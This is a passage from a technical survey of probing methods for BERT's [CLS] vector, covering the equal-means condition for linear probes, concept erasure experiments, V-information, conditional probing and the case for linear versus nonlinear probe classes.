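If the mean of class $k$ differs at all from the overall mean, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step against it lowers the loss. (The gradient is also minus the covariance between the vector and an indicator for class $k$, so one can equally state the condition as zero covariance.)

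In unmodified [CLS] vectors, the class means would be exactly equal only by coincidence. If a label has anything to do with the sentence, at least one of the 768 numbers will probably have a slightly different average in each class. Weak linear signals should therefore be much more common than complete failure. A finite sample also produces small differences in means by chance, even for random labels, so a probe has to achieve a lower loss than the constant prediction on new sentences, not just on the training set, to show a real signal.

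Equal class means don't rule out an accurate linear classifier either. Suppose a number is 0 in every negative example, while in positive examples it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression returns a constant. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies all the negative examples and three quarters of the positive ones correctly, which is 87.5% if the classes are equally common. Making the outliers rarer and more extreme, while keeping the mean at 0, brings the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. Real vectors are unlikely to be this lopsided, but a logistic regression at chance doesn't prove that every linear classifier would do badly.

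*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A linear score can have an AUC above 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. In the example just given, the raw number has an AUC of 0.75, but the fitted logistic regression has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on its training data because its output is constant.

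The condition also applies to the whole dataset and may not hold within parts of it. If we keep only the two points with $x_1 = 1$, the label is the sign of $x_2$, and a linear probe gets it right every time. In image vectors, He and colleagues found something comparable. After they equalised the means for one attribute of face photographs across all the images, classifiers could still predict that attribute among images with the same value of a second attribute, for all four image encoders tested. The same pattern could be present in a mixed set of sentences on which a linear probe scores at chance.

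### The same condition for richer probes

The same proof applies to a probe that is linear in some features $\phi(h)$, such as all products of two numbers from the vector. The probe learns nothing exactly when the classes have the same average features. In the four-point example, the averages of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are the same in both classes, but the average of $x_1x_2$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a quadratic probe can use that difference.

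Every possible probe fails only if the classes have identical distributions, a much stronger requirement than equal means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, turned this requirement into a training objective. They look for a projection of the vectors that minimises the distance between the classes' average features under a Gaussian kernel. A kernel is a similarity function that makes it possible to use a long list of features without computing them. For the Gaussian kernel, the list is infinite, and the distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

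### Taking a label out of real vectors

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method is a form of concept erasure, which is meant to remove a property such as gender from vectors, usually to stop later classifiers from relying on it. Concept erasure methods can create the equal-means condition in real vectors, so researchers can use them to test what nonlinear probes can still detect.

For two classes, the simplest method removes the component along the difference between the class means, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$:

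$$h' = h - \frac{\delta \cdot h}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}\,\delta$$

The means differed only in the direction of $\delta$, so they are now equal. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found that this one projection blocked linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of an earlier method. Belrose and colleagues' 2023 theorem explains why one projection is enough. Their method, LEACE, equalises the means while changing the vectors as little as possible.

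*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier for the unwanted label, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier on what remains. Ravfogel and colleagues count a label as protected when no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common class. Belrose and colleagues' standard is different because it concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. The four points meet Belrose and colleagues' standard but not Ravfogel and colleagues', since a line can classify three of the four correctly.

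Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to context-free GloVe word vectors. The data included the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words in the vocabulary. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. An MLP with one hidden layer then recovered the label with 85.0% accuracy, so the vectors still held most of the information in a form that the linear classifier couldn't use.

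The perfect score before erasure is unsurprising, because Ravfogel and colleagues had defined each word's bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he", which made the label linear by construction. After erasure, the MLP may have recovered the label from each word's neighbours. For a list of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of the 100 nearest words had originally leaned towards one gender. This count had a correlation of 0.85 with the profession's original bias before erasure and 0.73 afterwards. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries around groups of related words could use this remaining clustering.

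Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried a wider range of classifiers on GloVe vectors. Before erasure, every kernel classifier they tried predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure aimed at linear classifiers, the results were:

| Classifier | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|
| Linear | 54% |
| Polynomial kernel | 98% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97% |
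| RBF (Gaussian) kernel | 96% |
| Laplace kernel | 93% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 49% |

The sigmoid kernel is nonlinear too, yet it did no better than the linear classifier. The RBF result also conflicts with the 2020 experiment, in which an RBF-kernel classifier stayed at chance after INLP. The two experiments used different erasure methods, and probably different kernel settings. The later experiment also passed the erased vectors through a small neural network to bring them back into their original space, and this network may itself have rearranged some of the information about gender.

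Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues erased gender with nonlinear kernels, but an MLP still recovered it with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel they used. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel reached only 59%, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%. This is roughly what we'd expect from the condition for richer probes, because equalising the averages of one set of features doesn't necessarily equalise those of another.

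In 2022 Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues called protection against a varied set of nonlinear classifiers an open problem, and there has been clear progress since. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests with an MLP, an RBF-kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on short biographies. After erasure, all three predicted the subject's gender with an accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 points of that achieved by always guessing the more common gender. They still predicted the subject's profession correctly 73–75% of the time, so the vectors retained other information.

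An MLP's failure to recover a label is not, by itself, good evidence that the label was erased. In one experiment in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), MLPs scored at chance on erased vectors, while a kernel classifier recovered the label from the same vectors with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, retrained MLPs did about as well as the kernel classifier. The first MLPs had failed because they were hard to train, even though the label was still present.

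Belrose and colleagues point out that a vector might, in principle, contain a label in encrypted form, which no classifier could decode in a reasonable time under standard cryptographic assumptions. Mutual information would include the encrypted label in full, whereas V-information would include only what a chosen class of probes can use.

### Erasure on the [CLS] vector

The recovery rates of 85% and 97% are for GloVe word vectors. The same research groups also worked with BERT's [CLS] vector, but mostly to test whether removing gender harms the prediction of professions. They used nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions.

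Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP with 300 linear classifiers to remove gender information from the final-layer [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, erasure with an RBF kernel lowered profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%. Neither result shows how well an MLP could still have predicted gender from the erased [CLS] vectors.

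Belrose and colleagues tested for gender using logistic regression. After LEACE, its accuracy on frozen [CLS] vectors fell to chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors. The theorem covers only the sample from which LEACE computes the means, as He and colleagues stress, so it didn't guarantee the result on other biographies. Logistic regression also can't detect any nonlinear information about gender that remained.

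Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues concluded that gender in GloVe vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions, because INLP needed so many rounds to remove it. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) needed to remove only one direction from BERT's [CLS] vectors, where INLP took about 100 rounds. One direction is always enough to equalise the means of a label with two classes, so the number of rounds reflects how INLP works more than how BERT stores gender.

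Before erasure, a linear classifier could predict gender from the [CLS] vector with about 99% accuracy, so gender is not an example of a label that a linear probe misses in the original vector. If [CLS] behaves like the GloVe vectors, it contains gender in several forms, and the linear probe needs only one of them. Erasure removes that form, which makes the linear probe fail.

### Labels imposed on BERT features

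Researchers can also make a linear probe fail by inventing a new label and leaving the vectors unchanged. Roh, Ahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *SQUARE* to test a compact classifier based on a simulated quantum circuit. They ran sentence pairs from MNLI through frozen BERT and discarded the entailment labels. They then reduced each vector to its first two principal components, the two directions in which the vectors vary most, and computed a new label from those two numbers. The vectors were probably [CLS] vectors. The paper doesn't state this directly, but it mentions averaging the token vectors of some other models because those models have no [CLS].

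One rule arranges the labels like the squares of a checkerboard. With $x$ and $y$ as the two components, the label is positive where

$$\sin(2.7x)\,\sin(2.7y)$$

is above its median. Near the centre this expression is roughly $7.3\,xy$, so the four central squares reproduce the four-point example, and the pattern repeats further out. The other rule gives a positive label to points in a ring around the centre. If the points are spread fairly evenly in all directions, the ring and the rest have nearly the same mean, and a linear probe has little to work with. Roh and colleagues also dropped points close to the boundaries, which makes both tasks cleaner than a natural one.

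The table shows the AUC on test data, averaged over six runs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Classifier | Parameters | Checkerboard | Ring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank linear transformation | 77 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.542 |
| MLP | 961 | 0.487 | 0.710 | 0.598 |
| Polynomial features | 386 | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Sine and cosine features | 210 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| SQUARE | 281 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

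The two numbers determine the label, and classifiers given suitable nonlinear features predict it almost perfectly. The linear transformation stays close to chance. So does the MLP on the checkerboard, although it is nonlinear and has more parameters than any other classifier in the table. A researcher who had tried only those two classifiers could easily have concluded that the vectors didn't contain the checkerboard label.

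Roh and colleagues attribute the MLP's result to how they trained it, not to a limit on what an MLP can represent. Their other experiments support this. For these they kept 16 principal components and used a more complicated rule, with terms such as $z_5z_6$ and $\sin(1.4\,z_1z_2)$. In the main comparison, over eight sets of sentences, an MLP with 1,633 parameters was 68% accurate and a quadratic predictor 74%. In a second comparison, with a different procedure and four sets of sentences, a smaller MLP averaged 0.964 and a quadratic predictor 0.835. The comparisons differ in several ways, but the reversal makes it hard to treat either ranking as a fact about BERT's vectors.

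In the main comparison, a low-rank linear transformation reached 59% accuracy on the 16-component rule, where a constant answer would be right about half the time. This is probably because the rule contains the term $0.45\sin(z_8+z_9)$ as well as products. The sine term is nearly linear for small values, so it separates the class means. A linear probe can pick up this part of the rule and miss most of the rest. Natural labels may well also have a linear part that gives a moderate score and a nonlinear part that the probe misses.

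### Possible, but how common?

The imposed labels prove that frozen BERT features can determine a label that a linear probe cannot predict. The same is true of almost any set of vectors, since anyone can assign labels in a checkerboard pattern to points that vary in two directions. The linear probe fails because of the rule Roh and colleagues chose, so its failure does not show how often tense, sentiment or entailment follow such a pattern in the [CLS] vector. Roh and colleagues say they designed the 16-component rule to be rich in interactions, which may favour classifiers that compute them. On the original GLUE labels, SQUARE was no more accurate than an MLP.

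Natural labels may also be easier for a linear probe than a checkerboard, because BERT's nonlinear layers can process the relevant information first. Roh and colleagues computed each label from a few components of a finished vector, after BERT's processing was complete. For a property of the sentence itself, such as subject-verb agreement, BERT's layers could compare the number of the subject with that of the verb and store the result in its own direction. A linear probe on all 768 components could then read agreement directly. Alain and Bengio's image networks rearranged information in this way from layer to layer. However, BERT's pretraining doesn't specifically reward this in the final [CLS] vector, so how far it happens there has to be measured. That requires labels chosen without regard to the vectors, and linear and nonlinear probes trained with equal care on each label.

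## Information measured relative to a class of probes

A fair comparison of linear and nonlinear probes needs a common unit for the information each one extracts from a vector. Information theory provides the bit, but its standard measure, mutual information, ignores how hard a label is to extract. Under a weak assumption, the [CLS] vector has exactly as much mutual information with any label as the sentence itself does. V-information avoids this result by measuring only what a class of probes, fixed in advance, can extract.

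### The case for using the best probe

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the vector:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A balanced two-way label has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is positive 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty left for an ideal observer who sees the vector $h$ and knows exactly how probable each label is given that vector. Mutual information is the difference:

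$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$$

No researcher knows those probabilities, but a probe supplies estimates of them. If the true probabilities are $p(y \mid h)$ and the probe's are $q(y \mid h)$, its expected log loss in bits is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid h)\right] = H(Y \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The label's entropy minus the probe's loss is therefore at most the mutual information, and the gap between them shrinks as the probe improves.

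In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. Many others preferred simple probes because they feared that a complex one would learn the task instead of showing what the vector encodes. Pimentel and colleagues call this distinction a false dichotomy. If a probe can predict the tense of new sentences from their vectors alone, the vectors must contain information about tense, even if extracting it takes a complex probe.

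### Why nearly every label is present

BERT computes $h$ from the sentence $X$, so by the data processing inequality $h$ can't contain more information about a label than $X$ does. If some function $g$ recovers the sentence from the vector, $h$ can't contain less either, because the inequality applies to $g$ as well:

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;h) \ge I(Y;g(h)) = I(Y;X)$$

The two ends are equal, so the middle term must equal them too. Such a function exists as long as no two sentences have the same vector. It could be an enormous lookup table.

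Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would never coincide. They apply the same reasoning to single-token vectors as well as to whole sequences, so it covers [CLS].

BERT doesn't draw its vectors at random, though, and the assumption is false for [CLS] at layer 0, where its vector is the same for every sentence. In the final layer, after twelve rounds of attention, it would be surprising if two different sentences had exactly the same [CLS] vector. The vector also has enough bits to give every possible input a different value. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000, so an input takes fewer than 7,700 bits to write down, and the vector's 768 numbers of 32 bits each provide 24,576.

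Measured by mutual information, the final [CLS] vector almost certainly contains the tense of the main verb and the number of commas. The vector from an untrained BERT with random weights probably does too. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that even a code that assigns every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's representation of that sentence.

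Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, under their own definition, searching for syntax in BERT's vectors was "nonsensical". Their experiments also showed how far real probes are from the theoretical limit. They trained MLPs to predict a word's part of speech in eleven languages, either from multilingual BERT's vector for the word or from its fastText vector, which is the same in every context. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with varying depth, width and dropout and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In theory, BERT can't do worse than fastText, because the word can be identified from its BERT vector.

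In English, BERT reduced uncertainty about the label from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. In Turkish, BERT reduced it from 3.03 bits to 0.36, and fastText reduced it to 0.23. FastText did at least as well as BERT in six of the eleven languages, though BERT did better in all eleven on grammatical relations, which depend more on context. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the impossible results to limited training data and urged researchers to measure how easily information can be extracted instead.

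### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had meanwhile proposed a measure that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of functions that turn a vector into probabilities for each label, and let $\varnothing$ stand for having no vector at all. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right]$$

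$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

The infimum is the lowest expected loss that functions in the class can reach or approach. V-information is thus the number of bits by which the best predictor in the class improves on the best constant prediction. Xu and colleagues require that predictors in the class can always ignore the vector, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero, so V-information is never negative.

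If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, the best predictor is the ideal observer and V-information equals mutual information. Belrose and colleagues proved that if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, V-information is zero exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. For numerical labels, such as similarity ratings, V-information under a suitable class of linear predictors equals the $R^2$ of linear regression times the variance of the label.

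Adding functions to a class can't raise its lowest achievable loss. Xu and colleagues prove this separately for each of the two entropies, so V-information can't fall either, provided that the first entropy stays the same. Ordinary probes with bias terms meet this condition because they can all produce any constant prediction. An MLP with two ReLU units also includes every two-class linear probe, since

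$$w \cdot h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w \cdot h)$$

It follows that in the whole population of sentences

$$0 \le I_{\text{linear}}(h \to Y) \le I_{\text{MLP}}(h \to Y) \le I(Y;h)$$

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no mutual information with its topic but makes the topic far easier to predict for a reader with limited computing power. In the four-point example, multiplying the two numbers raises the linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

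This resolves the paradox that Alain and Bengio started from, since deeper layers can create linear V-information without adding any mutual information.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a set of sentences are in the past tense and half in the present, and two probes on the [CLS] vector have the following losses on held-out sentences. Most software reports losses in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits.

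| Predictor | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Linear probe | 0.555 | 0.80 | 0.20 bits |
| MLP probe | 0.381 | 0.55 | 0.45 bits |

The MLP can use 0.25 bits that the linear probe can't, and another 0.55 bits of uncertainty remain. If the sentence determines its tense and no two sentences share a vector, the mutual information is the full 1 bit, so the vector contains the missing 0.55 bits in a form this MLP didn't extract. With a more subjective label, some of the remaining uncertainty could come from disagreement between annotators.

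The values 0.20 and 0.45 are only estimates of V-information. Each trained probe is probably not the best in its class, so its held-out loss will on average be too high and the estimate too low. If an MLP does worse than a linear probe, training failed to find a good MLP, as apparently happened on the checkerboard labels, and the ordering of the classes still holds. Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimates from a finite sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for richer classes.

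Unlike accuracy, a measurement in bits also depends on the probe's confidence. On a balanced binary label, a probe that gives each of its answers a probability of 99.9% but is right only 90% of the time has an average loss of almost exactly 1 bit, so it would seem to have extracted no information. Lowering its confidence to 90% without changing any answers reduces the loss to 0.47 bits.

V-information describes what a class of probes can do with unlimited training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the 2020 argument to account for the amount of data. It models the probe as a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior and updates it on a given number of labelled examples, and measures how much the vector reduces that learner's loss.

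With no training examples, the measured information is zero. As examples are added, it converges to the V-information of the learner's class, or to mutual information if the class includes the true distribution. In between, it can be negative, as it was when a learner with very few examples overfitted to BERT's high-dimensional vectors and predicted worse than it would have from label frequencies alone. An MLP may therefore extract less information than a linear probe when trained on 500 examples but more when trained on 50,000.

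### Removing what a baseline already predicts

Some of the information a probe measures may come from an uninteresting source. For instance, most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can often tag a word correctly just by recognising it. Researchers usually correct for this by training a second probe on a baseline, such as context-free word vectors, and subtracting its score from the first probe's.

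Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw in subtracting the baseline's score. Suppose a vector recorded a word's part of speech only when the word itself was ambiguous. The vector would contain exactly the information the baseline lacks, but because ambiguous words are fairly rare, it would score lower than the baseline and the subtraction would give a negative result.

In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline vector $B$. One probe sees $B$ joined to $h$, and the other sees $B$ joined to a row of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

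$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

This removes whatever the class $\mathcal{V}$ can predict from $B$ alone. It doesn't remove information that $B$ contains in a form the class can't use, so if $h$ only rearranges $B$ to suit a linear probe, the information that becomes usable is still attributed to $h$.

Hewitt and colleagues compared plain subtraction with conditional probing, using linear probes on ELMo, a recurrent encoder from 2018, with its context-free input layer as the baseline. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore of information already available from the input layer. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information beyond that in the input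 layer persisted into much deeper layers than plain subtraction suggested. The two methods gave similar results for sentiment, although that experiment used averaged word vectors instead of [CLS].

The input layer at [CLS] would be a useless baseline because its vector is the same for every sentence. An average of the sentence's context-free word vectors would be more informative. It could help interpret Liu and Wu's near-perfect scores on clause constructions, where single words such as "way" reveal some of the answers. If [CLS] still contributed several tenths of a bit after conditioning on that average, the contribution couldn't come from word cues that a linear probe can already extract from the average.

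### Are linear functions a privileged class?

To measure V-information, the researcher must choose a class of probes. Hewitt and colleagues describe this choice as a hypothesis about how the vector encodes the label. Researchers commonly choose linear functions, but that hypothesis is good only if something in a network's training or architecture favours linear encodings.

Saphra and Lopez (2018) argue in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* that training doesn't aim to make most properties linearly extractable from intermediate layers, so failing to extract a property linearly "should not be equated to a failure to encode that property".

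Saphra and Lopez followed a recurrent language model through 50 passes over its training data. Probes with a hidden layer gave nearly constant results throughout, although the model was clearly improving. They therefore compared its layers with those of separate networks trained to predict tags, measuring how strongly the best-matching directions in the two correlated. Like a linear probe, this method finds only linear correspondences, but between the vectors of two networks instead of between a vector and a label.

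Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make the opposite case from the architecture of transformers, the type of network to which BERT and GPT belong. Much of a transformer reads vectors through matrices. Attention multiplies them by value and output matrices, and the last step of a language model multiplies them by an "unembedding" matrix to score every word in the vocabulary. Suppose such a readout can recover some feature as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, then

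$$w \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = 0$$

Their vectors can differ in any direction at right angles to $w$, but not along $w$. The readout therefore reads the feature from the same direction in every context, and a linear probe can do the same.

The theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature and describes the geometry that follows. It doesn't show that any particular label is linearly accessible. In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP as its output layer in place of the usual matrix. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden vectors reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the network learned a regular circular arrangement of the numbers, and the linear probe succeeded too. A network with a nonlinear output layer can evidently learn a linear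 encoding, but it doesn't have to.

BERT's final [CLS] vector is closer to this modified network than to a standard language model. Saurez and colleagues assume a decoder-only model (left-to-right, such as GPT) with a linear output layer, whereas BERT is an encoder whose pooler applies a tanh between the [CLS] vector and the next-sentence scores. The pooler first multiplies the vector by a matrix, but this matrix is 768 × 768 and can pass on nearly everything in the vector without singling out any direction.

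The architectural account therefore gives no reason to expect tense or sentiment to be linear in $h$. In lower layers, attention multiplies the [CLS] vector by value matrices and passes the result to other tokens, but feed-forward networks then process it nonlinearly, so a feature can be useful there too without being linearly accessible.

Theories based on predicting the next word don't cover [CLS] either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main theoretical results concern only the layer just before the unembedding matrix. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and the survey lists why as an open problem. It also argues that a testable claim about linearity has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

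In the survey's example from the board game Othello, probe accuracy depended heavily on the choice of label. Linear probes of a network trained on game records told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Since the players normally alternate, a piece's colour depends both on whether it belongs to the current player and on whose turn it is, which is the same kind of interaction as in the four-point example. A linear probe may therefore fail on [CLS] because the researcher's label combines two features that are each linearly accessible.

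### Probe families that don't depend on coordinates

Another argument for linear probes holds however training arranges information. The 768 numbers in a [CLS] vector are partly arbitrary, because we could multiply every final [CLS] vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and replace the pooler's $W_p$ with $W_pA^{-1}$ without changing BERT's next-sentence predictions. Arguably, what a class of probes can predict shouldn't depend on this choice of coordinates.

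Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out which classes meet this requirement. They show that if two models with linear output layers give identical scores on every input, their hidden vectors span the whole space, and their output matrices have full rank, then an invertible affine map, $h' = Ah + b$, relates their final hidden vectors. A family of probes is stable under such maps if, whenever it contains the score function $f(h)$, it also contains $f(Ah + b)$.

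Lee and Kondor also want the family of probes to be simple, which they define as being a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. Every score in the family is then a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. They prove that the only families with both properties, apart from the one containing just the zero function, are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of numbers.

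One direction holds because substituting $Ah + b$ into a polynomial gives a polynomial of the same degree. Other functions fail. For example, if a family contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, stability requires it to contain $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c)$ for every number $c$. These functions have kinks in different places, so no finite list can produce all of them.

MLP probes still meet the requirement of stability. Replacing $h$ with $Ah + b$ only changes the weights of the first layer, so the class of MLPs with 50 hidden units is as stable as the class of linear probes. But it isn't a linear space, because the sum of two such networks generally needs 100 units. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer polynomials to MLPs only under this definition of simplicity. In practice, a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, can remove stability even for linear probes, because it makes the result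 depend on the coordinates.

The theorem about equivalent models also does not apply directly to [CLS]. The next-sentence layer has only two outputs, so its matrix has rank at most 2. Two versions of BERT could therefore make the same next-sentence predictions even if no affine map relates their [CLS] vectors. It is still reasonable to require a probe on [CLS] to be stable under affine maps, but that may not be enough.

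If linear probes are one member of a series, quadratic probes are the natural next step. A full quadratic score on 768 numbers has 296,065 coefficients. Lee and Kondor also use a much smaller version with a single product of two linear functions:

$$f(h) = \alpha\,(u \cdot h + a)(v \cdot h + c) + w \cdot h + b$$

They tested both versions on subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of left-to-right language models. They first trained 30 linear probes on the vectors of individual words and collected the 60 resulting scores for a subject and a verb. A second classifier then predicted from these scores whether the two words agreed in number. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

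| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Single product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single product beat the linear classifier by 17 to 20 points. It also beat the full quadratic, which is more flexible but overfit, scoring nearly perfectly on its training data. Linear and product-based classifiers applied directly to the raw vectors scored 20 to 32 points below the single product. Most of the single product's success therefore depended on extracting simple features with linear probes before combining them.

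This is good evidence that a quadratic probe helps when the label is a product of two features, but Lee and Kondor built the task to have that form. They also took the subject and verb in each pair from different sentences, so Pythia could not compare the two words. BERT processes the two words together, and if it already encodes the result of the comparison as a linear feature at [CLS], a quadratic probe may add very little.

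### Matching the class to the reader

A developer who plans to train logistic regression on frozen [CLS] vectors needs to know the linear V-information and how much of it the model can learn to use from the available labels. Information that only an MLP can use won't help that system, but the amount indicates how much adding a hidden layer might help. If the nonlinear probe also does badly, mean pooling or another encoder may be an easier fix.

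Privacy calls for a much larger class. Someone who publishes vectors and wants to hide the writers' gender can't control which classifiers other people will train. Mutual information is then the relevant limit, and Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest probe makes sense. Even so, the failure of one strong probe proves little, as the erasure experiments showed when a kernel classifier recovered a label that MLPs had missed. (For questions about how much a strong probe had to learn for itself, researchers use selectivity or description length, which bring in the probe's capacity or its training data.)

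Even the class of linear functions is too large for measuring what the model itself uses. A researcher can train a probe to read any direction that predicts the label, but the weights in the rest of the model are already fixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows how much this difference matters in left-to-right models. Steering a model means adding a direction to its hidden vectors to change its output, for example from "London" to "Paris".

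At each layer, Billa applied the model's own output matrix to the hidden vectors and counted how often it already gave the right answer. He also trained a small MLP to adjust the vectors before they reached that matrix, and he calls the resulting gain in accuracy the probe gap. On geography questions in Google's Gemma-2-2B language model, the output matrix alone reached 28% accuracy at its best layer, while adding the MLP raised accuracy to 100%.

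Across 24 sets of questions with two possible answers, the accuracy of the output matrix at its best layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. Part of this correlation comes from sets where accuracy and the steering effect were both near zero. Among sets with accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but was at least 0.84 in the other three.

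Billa interprets a large probe gap as evidence of nonlinear encoding, but the comparison can't establish that because Billa trained the MLP on the questions and left the output matrix unchanged. A trained linear adjustment might have closed much of the gap. A trained logistic regression was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. A researcher can therefore extract information linearly at layers well before it lies in a direction that the output matrix uses. The linear–nonlinear gap requires both probes to be trained on the same labels, so Billa's probe gap is a different quantity.

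The pooler and the next-sentence layer take the place of the output matrix at BERT's final [CLS] position. An equivalent experiment would be to find the direction that separates past from present tense, shift $h$ along it, and check whether the next-sentence prediction changes.

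## How much nonlinear probes add on real tasks

On most ordinary linguistic labels, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raises the score by zero to two points. Gains tend to be larger for labels about a pair of words or texts, where the probe has to compare two vectors. Almost all of this evidence comes from averaged sentence vectors or single-word vectors. Published comparisons of the two probes on the same final [CLS] vectors with natural labels are hard to find, so any estimate for [CLS] is partly inferred from results on other vectors.

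### Sentence vectors

In 2019 Ma and colleagues replaced the logistic regression in their SentEval experiments with an MLP and found "no significant changes in performance". They concluded that a linear readout can extract most linguistic properties. They gave no scores for the MLP, so it could have gained a point or so. They also made the remark while comparing mean-pooled vectors, so it is indirect evidence about [CLS].

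Another of their results supports the conclusion. With logistic regression, the averaged top-layer vectors scored only 66.3 on surface properties such as sentence length, on a scale where 100 is the best model's score. If these vectors had held the missing information in a nonlinear form, an MLP should have raised the score a good deal. Appending the averaged vectors from the bottom layer did raise it, to 87.4, and also raised the score for syntactic properties from 89.5 to 94.1. The top-layer vectors apparently lacked some information about the sentence, so a more flexible boundary would have helped little.

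When Ma and colleagues ranked passages by how well they answered a question, an MLP usually did 1–2 percent better than logistic regression. BERT encoded the question and each passage separately, and the classifier learned from these frozen vectors to score correct passages above wrong ones. On the main measure for each of the four datasets, a fine-tuned BERT that read the question and passage together beat the frozen vectors by 10 to 33 points, so the MLP's hidden layer closed little of that gap.

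The figure of 1–2 percent also leaves out most of the nonlinearity in the task. Suppose a linear probe received only $u$ and $v$. Its score would be

$$s(u,v) = a \cdot u + b \cdot v + c$$

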